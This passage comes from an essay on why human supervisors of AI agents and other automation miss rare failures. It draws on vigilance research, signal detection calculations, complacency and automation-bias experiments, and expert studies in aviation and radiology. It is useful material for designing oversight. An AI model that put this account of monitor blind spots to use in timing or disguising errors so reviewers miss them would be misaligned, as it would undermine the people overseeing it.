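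*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments in which trained radiologists and US airport screeners were also susceptible to the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that breast-screening readers have missed as many as 30% of rare cancers in such research. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, professionals and novices did not differ reliably in how far their criterion moved. A professional may still start with much higher sensitivity than a novice, but become stricter by the same amount when targets are rare.

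Searchers also give up sooner. Eye-tracking studies cited in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people looked at fewer objects in each image when targets were rare. Of the six steps, rarity affects looking as well as deciding. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of harmless commands may stop reading before the end of the path.

Feedback after every trial makes the shift larger, probably because most of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In one set of experiments on identifying cancerous blood cells, both novices and experts became stricter when they received feedback, but neither group did so reliably without it. Supervisors of agents may get misleading feedback, because nothing bad seems to happen whether they approve a correct action or one with a silent defect.

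The tendency to miss rare targets is difficult to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and making people answer more slowly. The only one that raised detection of rare targets alternated short bursts, in which targets were common and people received feedback, with longer periods of few targets and no feedback. It also produced more false alarms. Planting test targets among real cases is a related remedy.

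### How rarity changes the best criterion

Signal detection theory can show how much rarity alone should matter. It treats the evidence that an action is a failure as a number that varies from case to case. For correct actions, the numbers follow a bell curve. For failures, they follow a second bell curve of the same width whose centre is higher by d′. The supervisor stops an action when the evidence exceeds the criterion c, measured from the midpoint between the two centres. Then

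hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Suppose that a share p of the agent's actions are failures, and that a miss costs as much as a false alarm. To make the fewest errors, the supervisor should stop an action only when it is more likely to be a failure than not. The odds against a failure start at (1 − p)/p, so the evidence must favour a failure by at least that ratio. With bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the evidence ratio rises by d′ for each unit above the midpoint. The error-minimising criterion is therefore

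c = ln((1 − p)/p) ÷ d′

If half of all actions are failures, the best criterion c is 0, and supervisors with a d′ of 2, 3 and 4 catch 84%, 93% and 98% of the failures. If 1% are failures, the logarithm is about 4.6, and the best criteria are 2.30, 1.53 and 1.15. The same supervisors then catch about 10%, 49% and 80% of the failures.

Skill therefore matters much more when failures are rare, but the most skilled of these supervisors still misses one failure in five. The least skilled one isn't being careless, because they make about 95 errors in 10,000 actions and approving everything would produce 100. If the agent improves until only one action in a thousand is a failure, even the supervisor with a d′ of 4 catches just 61%. Fewer failures get through in total because the agent makes fewer, but each one is more likely to be missed.

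Few supervisors should weigh the two errors equally. If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, the best criterion becomes

c = (ln((1 − p)/p) − ln k) ÷ d′

The table gives the results for 10,000 actions, of which 100 are failures.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Equal costs | A miss costs 10 times as much | A miss costs 99 times as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 caught, 5 false alarms | 44 caught, 158 false alarms | 84 caught, 1,571 false alarms |
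| 3 | 49 caught, 12 false alarms | 77 caught, 117 false alarms | 93 caught, 661 false alarms |
| 4 | 80 caught, 8 false alarms | 92 caught, 50 false alarms | 98 caught, 225 false alarms |

In the last column, a miss is harmful enough to exactly offset the rarity of failures, so c returns to 0. Unless sensitivity is high, the extra hits come with a great many interruptions. A company that stands to lose customer records might gladly accept them, but the supervisor has less reason to, because he or she deals with the interruptions every day and may never see a disaster.

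People don't follow the formula exactly. If Wolfe's participants had a neutral criterion when half the images contained a target, their 7% miss rate implies a d′ of about 3. Minimising errors at 1% prevalence would then have meant missing about 53% of the targets. They missed 30%, so they became stricter, but less so than the equal-cost formula requires. Rewards can also move the criterion. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets improved the detection of rare ones, though rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

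The formula also assumes that the supervisor examines every action. If the supervisor approves 5% of them by default because of lapses in attention, the best hit rate in the equal-cost column falls from 80% to 76%.

### Whether the decline appears in real jobs

A 1976 symposium, whose proceedings R. Mackie edited, discussed the relevance of vigilance research to operational work. P. A. Hancock has since suggested that the experiments themselves may create the vigilance decrement. Participants watch a dull display they didn't choose, at a pace they can't control, and missing a signal has no serious consequences.

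Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found only four earlier studies of vigilance in real jobs. A wartime report on radar operators found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes, but gave few details of its methods. A later study of 16 radar operators, with simulated data mixed into live air traffic, found no decline. At an airport, baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes. The fourth study, of breast screening in Norway, found a small decline in the number of cancers detected.

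English breast screening provided a much larger test. Two experts examine each woman's X-rays, normally in the same order, so if both tire towards the end of a batch, they are tired for the same women. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol for a randomised trial, proposed having the second reader work backwards through half of the batches. If readers' performance declined over a batch, this should have raised the number of cancers found. The trial covered more than a million women at 46 centres, and the results, published in 2016, showed no benefit.

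That result alone doesn't rule out a decline. The median batch covered 35 women, and readers took a median of 36 seconds for each, so many batches took less than half an hour. But readers often worked through several batches without stopping, and the software recorded the time of every decision. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used those records to follow 360 experts through as many as 200 cases in a row, which took most of them more than two hours. The share of cancers they detected did not fall.

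Readers recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th case, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their average time per case fell from about 74 to 55 seconds. Their sensitivity, measured as d′, showed no corresponding fall, but they applied a stricter criterion for recall, as observers do in the laboratory. The pattern held when readers took the cases in reverse order and when the researchers compared only sessions of similar length.

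A stricter criterion would normally reduce hits. It didn't here, probably because the readers began with a very lenient one. About 1% of the women had cancer, so most recalls were false alarms, and a slightly stricter reader could stop recalling the women with the faintest signs without missing many cancers. In Norway, where the same shift seems to have occurred, detections fell by 5% over the first 100 cases and false alarms by 19%. A supervisor who already approves nearly everything can't become stricter about what to flag without missing more real problems.

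The English readers also controlled their own pace. An X-ray stays on the screen until the reader decides, and readers could take breaks when they wanted, so those who felt tired may have stopped before their accuracy suffered. A permission prompt also waits for a decision, although experiments have found that detection falls over a series of prompts. A running agent is more like a wartime radar screen, because its actions go by whether or not anyone is looking. Pace also seemed to matter in the airport study, where screeners controlled the timing and showed little decline at low or medium workloads, but did show one when bags came at a high rate.

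## Laboratory experiments on trust and reliance

In the experiments on long watches, people looked for signals without the help of automation. An agent's supervisor oversees a machine that usually does the work correctly, and has to catch its errors. Each correct action gives the supervisor more reason to expect the next one to be correct, and a check that finds nothing takes time from other work, so people check less. Researchers call it automation complacency when someone checks an automated system less than its failures warrant, typically while busy with other tasks.

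### Constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiments to show that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a simplified flight simulation on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the main experiment in detail. In it, 24 adults used a joystick to keep a target in the middle of a window, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. The computer handled a third task, monitoring four temperature and pressure gauges.

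Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges drifted off centre. Usually the computer detected the drift, turned on a red light and corrected the fault in four seconds. When it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to spot the drift and press a key.

For some participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant. Half of them had a computer that caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, and half had one that caught 9. For everyone else, the computer alternated between the two rates from block to block.

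The constant and variable groups detected failures at similar rates at first, but after about 20 minutes the constant group was catching far fewer. Detection rose above 80% in the variable group after the fourth block and stayed low in the constant group. The number of failures doesn't explain the gap, because each person in the variable group faced an average of 4.5 failures per block, the same as the average across the constant group. Within the constant group, people whose computer missed seven faults per block did not do significantly better than people whose computer missed two. This is surprising given the prevalence effect, though with so few participants a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

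Parasuraman and colleagues borrowed their explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer. On this account, people who repeatedly encounter a device that behaves the same way form a fixed view of it early on and then stop revising that view, but they stay open-minded if its performance keeps changing. A simpler explanation may be that ordinary learning produces both complacency and the effect of variable reliability. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) reproduced both in a computer model based on the principles of simple learning networks.

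People missed these failures only when they had other things to do. When the gauges were their only task, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the computer's reliability was constant, so anyone who was looking could evidently see the drifting pointers.

The instructions probably encouraged participants to look away from the gauges. The researchers told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the computer would watch the gauges, but added that it was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. But both groups heard the same instructions, and the variable group caught more failures without doing worse at the other two tasks. Participants in the constant group could apparently have checked the gauges more with little harm to their other tasks.

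For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring. The constant group then improved but never matched the variable group, even though both groups now faced the same 16 faults per block. All participants had detected most faults in practice sessions without the computer's help, so the constant group had not started out less able.

Real supervisors may behave differently because they choose their own side tasks and have more at stake. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, but that the findings were inconsistent.

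### The first failure

People in the gauge experiment knew from the instructions that the computer would miss faults, and they had chances to see it happen in every block. Users of a more reliable system may never have seen it fail. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, gives the example of a system that fails 0.1% of the time across all its users but has never failed for the typical one. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, about 61% of people who watch 500 actions will see no failures. Those people could reasonably conclude from their own experience that the system is perfect.

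People respond especially poorly to an automated system's first failure, which researchers call the first-failure effect. To study it, they have participants work with automation that performs perfectly for a while and then fails without warning. Each participant provides only one such trial, because afterwards they know the system can fail.

Wickens describes an experiment in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of good advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought one of the aircraft too close to a third. Participants resolved fewer conflicts on this trial than they had when the aid was correct.

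An aid can fail by giving wrong advice or none, and the two failures call for different responses. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared them in a simulation where people diagnosed faults in an industrial process. One group worked without an aid. The others had an aid that gave correct advice for several trials, then gave some of them a wrong diagnosis and the rest no diagnosis.

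The aid made people faster and more accurate and reduced their workload while it was correct. When its advice disappeared, people took longer to reach a diagnosis and became somewhat less accurate. Their accuracy fell much further when the advice was wrong.

Wickens and colleagues attribute the larger drop to automation bias, which means relying on an aid's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. Acting on wrong advice is an error of commission. They attribute the smaller drop to complacency, because people had not kept track of the process and needed time to catch up. The difference makes sense, because missing advice at least alerts people that they must diagnose the problem themselves. But if an aid's silence normally meant that all was well, as with the green light in the gauge experiment, people might not notice that anything was missing and so fail to act, which is an error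 of omission.

An agent that stops and reports that it can't find the test data is like the aid that gave no advice. An agent that confidently presents a deletion command with the wrong path gives the engineer a ready-made answer and no obvious reason to look for another. The experiment suggests that the second agent is more dangerous, although it measured diagnosis, not command approval.

### How trust rises and falls

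A machine's past performance may affect how closely people check it by changing how much they trust it. In the 1990s, researchers studied trust by having people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, where they could control the equipment by hand or leave it to automatic controllers.

Lee and Moray (1992) introduced faults into the plant and tracked the operators' trust in the controllers. They modeled trust with an equation in which its current level depends partly on its earlier level and partly on the plant's recent performance and faults. A fault can therefore keep lowering trust after it occurs, and trust takes time to recover.

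Trust alone did not explain when operators took over, so Lee and Moray proposed that people compare their trust in the automatic controller with their confidence in their own manual control. An operator who moderately trusts the controller may leave it running if unsure of doing better, while a more confident operator with the same trust takes over. Skill in the field could therefore make a supervisor more willing to intervene, though confidence doesn't always match skill. That willingness also doesn't help with a failure the supervisor hasn't noticed.

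In 1996, Bonnie Muir and Moray reported two further experiments with a simulated plant. Any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered operators' trust, even if the incompetence had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to separate components. Operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more.

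Less monitoring can be appropriate, since some machines deserve more trust than others. Muir had earlier defined calibrated trust as trust that exactly matches what a system can do and how well it performs (repeated in Kraus, 2019). People with too much trust rely on a system when they shouldn't, and people with too little ignore it or switch it off.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, add two requirements to calibration, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If agent A is right 90% of the time and agent B 99.9% of the time, a user who trusts them almost equally has poor resolution. Specificity means that trust should attach to a particular function and change when that function's performance changes. A programmer might rightly trust an agent to rename variables but not to delete files, and might need to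 revise both judgements after a software update.

Specificity is difficult for the supervisor of a general-purpose agent. An agent may write a thousand good functions before it first works with customer records, and those functions are weak evidence of how it will handle a deletion. Lee and See also distinguish three bases for trust: how well a system has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Knowing how a system works is particularly useful when there is no relevant history. An engineer who knows that agents sometimes misread folder structures has reason to check a path even if this agent has never got one wrong.

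Even well-calibrated trust doesn't guarantee suitable checking. Wickens notes that people's stated trust in automation often correlates positively but weakly with how much they depend on it. People may do a job themselves because they enjoy it, even though they trust the machine. They may use a machine they distrust because they are overloaded or their employer requires it. Muir and Moray's operators, who were free to choose manual control, had fewer such reasons to act against their trust.

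A company that asks its engineers whether they trust an agent therefore won't learn much about how carefully they read its commands. To measure that, it would have to record what they open and how long they spend on it, or plant errors and count how many the engineers catch.

### Losing track of the situation

A supervisor who notices a problem still needs situation awareness, which means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them and predicting what will happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how people lost it in a navigation task they performed with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. When the program failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

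Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they shifted from active to passive processing of information. If so, people can lose awareness even while they are paying attention. Wickens connects this to the generation effect in memory research, in which people remember things better when they have produced them than when they have only seen them. An engineer who has typed every path that morning will probably remember which folder holds the live records better than one who has watched an agent type the same paths.

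Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for how much of a job a machine does in place of its user. The degree rises as the machine takes over later stages of the job or does more within a stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A program that highlights unusual files has a low degree of automation, and an agent that decides which files to delete and deletes them has a high one.

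The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Linda Onnasch, of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. People with more automation performed better and had less work while the automation functioned. When it broke down and they had to continue by hand, they performed worse than people who had been using less automation. Wickens calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

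The meta-analysis measured these relationships with a rank correlation, which is +1 if every increase in automation improved performance and −1 if every increase made it worse. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after a breakdown and −0.29 for situation awareness. The harms were greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

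These numbers are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. The original papers rarely gave the statistics needed for an ordinary meta-analysis, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and treated non-significant differences as ties. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and three of those found no effect. Wickens describes the link with situation awareness as weak and cautions that a correlation doesn't show that lost awareness caused the poorer performance.

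In one experiment that Wickens describes, people steered a simulated robotic arm around obstacles. Some did it by hand, some followed an orange line that showed the right path, and some watched an autopilot follow the line. They practised for several hours and completed six trials in which everything worked. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line ran into a table, and the alarm that should have warned of the collision also failed.

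People using the autopilot performed best on the normal trials but worst on the seventh. The line alone also improved performance on the normal trials, and it made performance during the failure only slightly worse. Participants in both groups saw the same misleading line, but those without the autopilot had to move the arm along it themselves.

It is uncertain how far the lumberjack effect applies to skilled people in complex jobs, since 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. As the degree of automation rose, the crews' situation awareness improved and their performance after failures did not decline.

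Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the effect properly. The automation guided crews through written procedures and worked throughout, while the failure was in a plant valve. More automation might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The situation awareness questions were about which readings were important, not their current values, so a crew could answer from general knowledge. With only eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, the study might also have been too small to detect a real difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them more out of touch.

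In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. The objection about the valve remains the strongest.

Supervisors have to cope with an agent's own errors, which the experiment did not include. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that results from students and simple tasks apply to expert crews.

### When not checking is correct

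Moray disputed the assumption made so far that a missed failure is a sign that people check too little. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes a 2000 paper in which Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argue that calling behaviour complacent blames operators for what may be poor system design.

Moray points out that a person watching several things can't look at all of them at once. The sensible policy is to look most often at whatever is most likely to need attention, and only occasionally at something that almost never goes wrong. Someone who follows this policy perfectly will still sometimes be looking elsewhere when the reliable system fails. To show that a person was complacent, a researcher must therefore work out how often they should have looked and show that they looked less often.

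*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to model the best pattern of looking for a flight simulation with one automated task. In the model, this pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. Judged against it, people in existing data who had constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, which supports part of the original finding. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

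Other research suggests that people divide their attention sensibly. Jokinen and colleagues (2021) built a model of a driver who shares attention between the road and a task inside the car, weighing the value of each against beliefs about risk. Its predictions fitted the behaviour of people in a driving simulator.

Moray's point can be put as a simple rule. A check is worth making when

p × q × L > cost of the check

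where p is the chance that the action is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal the error, and L is the loss that catching it would prevent. If p is 0.001, q is 0.5 and L is $1,000, the check is worth $0.50 on average. If it takes a dollar's worth of the supervisor's time, it isn't worth making. If L is $1 million, the same check is worth $500, and skipping it is a serious mistake.

Expertise can make a check more or less worthwhile. Suppose a skilled engineer would spot the error 90% of the time and needs half as long to check. The check in the first example is then worth $0.90 and costs $0.50, so the engineer should make it, although a beginner should skip it. But if the engineer's time is twice as expensive, the check costs $1 and is no longer worthwhile. Experience with the tool mainly affects the supervisor's estimate of p. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose paper Aerossurance summarises,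 suggests that experience can make people feel safer and so take greater risks.

By this rule, the people who missed drifting pointers in the gauge experiment may have had little reason to look, because an unnoticed fault corrected itself after ten seconds and harmed nobody. But their computer missed at least one fault in eight, and the variable group's results suggest that extra checks had almost no downside. The experiment shows that people catch fewer faults when the computer's performance is steady, but it can't show that they were being irrational.

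The rule leads to a different decision when someone else bears the loss. In the $1 million example, suppose customers bear nearly all of the loss and the engineer expects to lose only $1,000, through a lost bonus or damaged reputation. The check is worth $500 to everyone affected but only $0.50 to the engineer, who pays $1 for it. An engineer who considers only personal costs will skip it every time. Telling the engineer to be more careful doesn't change either the $0.50 or the $1, but an employer could change the calculation by paying for the time or making checks cheaper.

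The rule is also hard to apply when nobody knows p. If an error would lose $1 million, a $1 check with a 50% chance of finding it is worth making unless p is below one in 500,000. A supervisor relying on past performance alone would need to see about 1.5 million actions in a row without an error to establish with 95% confidence that p is that low. A thousand correct actions would rule out only error rates above about one in 330.

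Those actions would also have to resemble the one under review, and someone would need to have verified them, because defects can be silent. A supervisor who rarely checks will therefore tend to underestimate p and then see even less reason to check. Occasional checks can be worthwhile even when the rule doesn't justify them, because they catch individual errors and also show how often the agent is wrong.

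## Tests of professionals working with automated aids

Many of the experiments on trust and reliance tested students, who had no professional habits to rely on. Companies usually choose people with years of experience in the field to supervise agents, and expect that experience to help. Researchers have tested that expectation by giving pilots, air traffic controllers and doctors automated aids and deliberately making the aids fail. Experience reduced errors in some of these tests but did not eliminate them in any.

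Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as beginners. They found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that teams are susceptible as well as individuals.

The review establishes that experts are affected, but not that they are affected as much as beginners. To measure the effect of experience, researchers have to give the same task and the same faulty aid to people with different amounts of it, and the best-known aviation experiments tested only professionals. The term "simple practice" also needs qualifying, because somebody who practises with an aid that nearly always works gets a lot of practice at relying on it and very little at catching its mistakes.

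### Pilots and a false fire warning

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the old dials. According to Aviation Today (2000), the pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the system that reports engine faults falsely indicated a fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that the cockpit offered five other indications of an engine fire.

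Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. They answered on a questionnaire afterwards that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other indications it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots knew the right rule but did not apply it when the warning came. In their own answers, they judged the shutdown to be the more dangerous choice. This counts against the defence that a supervisor should act on weaker evidence when ignoring a real fire may do far more harm than losing one engine.

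This may happen because a pilot never looks at the other indicators, looks but decides to trust the computer over them, or looks straight at them without taking in what they show. Knowledge of engines should help most against the second mistake. It does little for a pilot who never looks, and expertise would do just as little for the engineer in the deletion example if the agent's summary made reading the path seem unnecessary.

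Asking people what they checked doesn't settle which of these happened. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so a supervisor who sincerely reports having checked a command may be wrong.

The researchers also varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and it may simply mean that careful pilots also feel responsible.

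### How much the aid itself contributes

The false fire warning shows that professionals follow a wrong alert, but not how they would have performed without an alert system. In another study, mentioned in Aviation Today, 75% of crews with automatic fault-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists. This suggests that the equipment was a cause, since pilots in both groups presumably knew how engines work.

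Linda Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes a more controlled comparison, with 80 students instead of pilots. The students tracked a target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and responded when any gauge entered a red zone. Half of them had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the computer made mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

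The computer failed to alert students to six of the 100 events. Students with the computer missed 41% of those six events on average, while students without it missed 3%. In six other events, the computer gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed these instructions 65% of the time, and only one student never followed any of them.

The students followed the computer even though they underestimated its accuracy. It was right about 94% of the time, and on average they guessed about 82%. Overall, they gave 89 correct responses out of 100 with the aid, compared with 84 without it. A manager looking only at these totals would have correctly concluded that the computer was worth having, but would have missed how badly the students handled its failures.

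The two groups had different tasks, and a false fire warning is more alarming than a wrong instruction about a gauge, so the difference between the students' 65% and the pilots' near-unanimity doesn't show that experts do worse.

In an experiment that again used students, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had not announced (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong instructions (errors of commission). Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Mosier and colleagues ran a follow-up with professional flight crews, published in 2001 as *Aircrews and Automation Bias*. The bias persisted in these crews too, and neither training nor on-screen reminders to verify had an effect.

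Training may have helped the students deal with wrong instructions because an instruction arrives at a definite moment, and people can learn to check then. To notice problems the aid doesn't report, they have to check all the time.

### Air traffic controllers

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots and controllers would share decisions that controllers now make. An automated aid warned the controllers when two aircraft were heading for a conflict.

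When the aid worked reliably, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

This design is more useful for studying expertise than the false fire warning, because it shows how professionals handle the same problem with and without the aid. The controllers evidently had the skill to find the conflict, but the aid made them less likely to use that skill. The result depends on one particular conflict in a simulation, and the experiment included no beginners, so it cannot show whether trainees' performance would have dropped more.

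### Radiologists at three levels of experience

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues made the comparison missing from the aviation studies. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

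| Radiologists' experience | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the machine's suggestions were right, but when the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced. This is the clearest evidence that skill in the field helps people catch a machine's errors. It also means that an organisation can't identify its best supervisors from their results when the machine is right.

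The very experienced group did much better than the beginners when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but still gave a wrong rating in more than half of those cases. The moderately experienced group did only five percentage points better than the beginners. If the same pattern held elsewhere, a few years in a job would not be enough to make someone good at catching a machine's errors, though 27 people in three groups are too few to establish how performance changes with experience.

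These percentages probably don't apply in a real clinic. The radiologists may have taken less care than usual because their ratings affected no patients. Suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than those of a system in clinical use. This gave the radiologists more reason to become suspicious than they would have in practice, and the research on rare targets suggests that people might catch a smaller share of errors when errors are less frequent. The table also compares correct suggestions with wrong ones, rather than with unaided reading. Correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column, so the fall from 82.3% to 45.5% doesn't measure how much worse the experts did than they would have unaided.

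Another experiment that Sánchez reviews did include an unaided condition. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. For the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median reader found 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. The AI's error was a failure to alert the readers, as it was when the students' computer announced nothing. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose cases with many AI errors, but the loss was large and the readers were professionals.

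In one experiment, physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what looks like misplaced trust in machines may therefore be how doctors ordinarily use a second opinion when they are unsure.

AI can still help specialists. In a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading work by 44%. Cancers discovered between screenings did not increase, as they might have if readers were missing more.

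A calculation shows how both results can hold. Suppose that 100 women have cancer and that readers working alone would find 71 of the cancers, with the same success rate for those the AI marks and those it misses. The AI marks 90. With its help, the readers find 95% of the marked cancers and 39% of the other ten, or about 89 in all. That is 18 more than they would find alone, although they miss about three that they would have found without the AI. A company that adopts a reliable agent faces the same trade-off, except that the harm from one failure can far exceed the benefit of an average success.

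### Physicians and language models

Checking a language model's diagnosis and fluent explanation takes a physician more work than checking a mammogram prompt takes a radiologist, because the prompt marks a place in the image where the radiologist can look.

Goh and colleagues asked 50 physicians to work through written cases, some with their usual reference material and some with the language model GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians gained little from access to a model that outperformed them, and GPT-4's age does not change that finding. The researchers suggested that physicians may have asked poor questions, held on to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

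If physicians did dismiss correct advice, their trouble was not simply too much trust in the machine.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of how flawed advice affected 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult or ignore a language model's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the ones who received unaltered suggestions.

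The result shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune. The training may still have helped, since untrained physicians might have done much worse. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often than others do. The review also describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions and incorrect advice made them worse than they were with no advice. People deferred to the AI more when its output was harder to verify.

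Sánchez offers a hypothesis that would fit both the screening trial and the GPT-4 trial, though no trial has tested it directly. Skill in the field lets a doctor check a marked spot on an image quickly and accurately. Checking a diagnosis, however, takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, so the doctor has to either redo the work or take the answer on trust. If the hypothesis is right, the same supervisor could be good at catching an agent's wrong file path but poor at catching a mistaken plan.

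The trials with written cases are also an easier test than supervising an agent, because the relevant facts are on the page and nothing happens until the physician answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised evidence on these tools comes from static text cases or structured tasks.

### What knowing about AI is worth

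In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. They also measured each participant's knowledge of AI and experience with it.

People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, while those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, a tendency that levelled off among people with the most. The participants were members of the public, so the study doesn't show how skilled professionals with the same knowledge of AI would behave. The results suggest that a short introduction to a tool could move some people from too little trust to too much.

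*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a later policy brief by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), reports something similar among drivers. It cites research in which people who learned about driver-assistance systems only by using them came to misuse or misunderstand them after a few drives. In another study, drivers who began with a more capable system carried their trust over to other systems that might be less capable. A programmer who switches from one agent to another could make the same mistake.

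Knowing a product well doesn't prevent inattention. Jon McNeill was president of Tesla when he tested its Autopilot driving system in 2016. He wrote that he got "so comfortable under Autopilot" that he missed his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. This is only an anecdote, but ignorance of the rules doesn't explain it, since McNeill added that this was not a recommended use.

### Skills that fade

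Experts may also lose some of their advantage as they use the aid. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators who only monitor would lose the skills they need in an emergency, and researchers have since looked for this loss in working professionals.

Budzyń and colleagues published the most direct medical evidence in 2025. They studied colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after.

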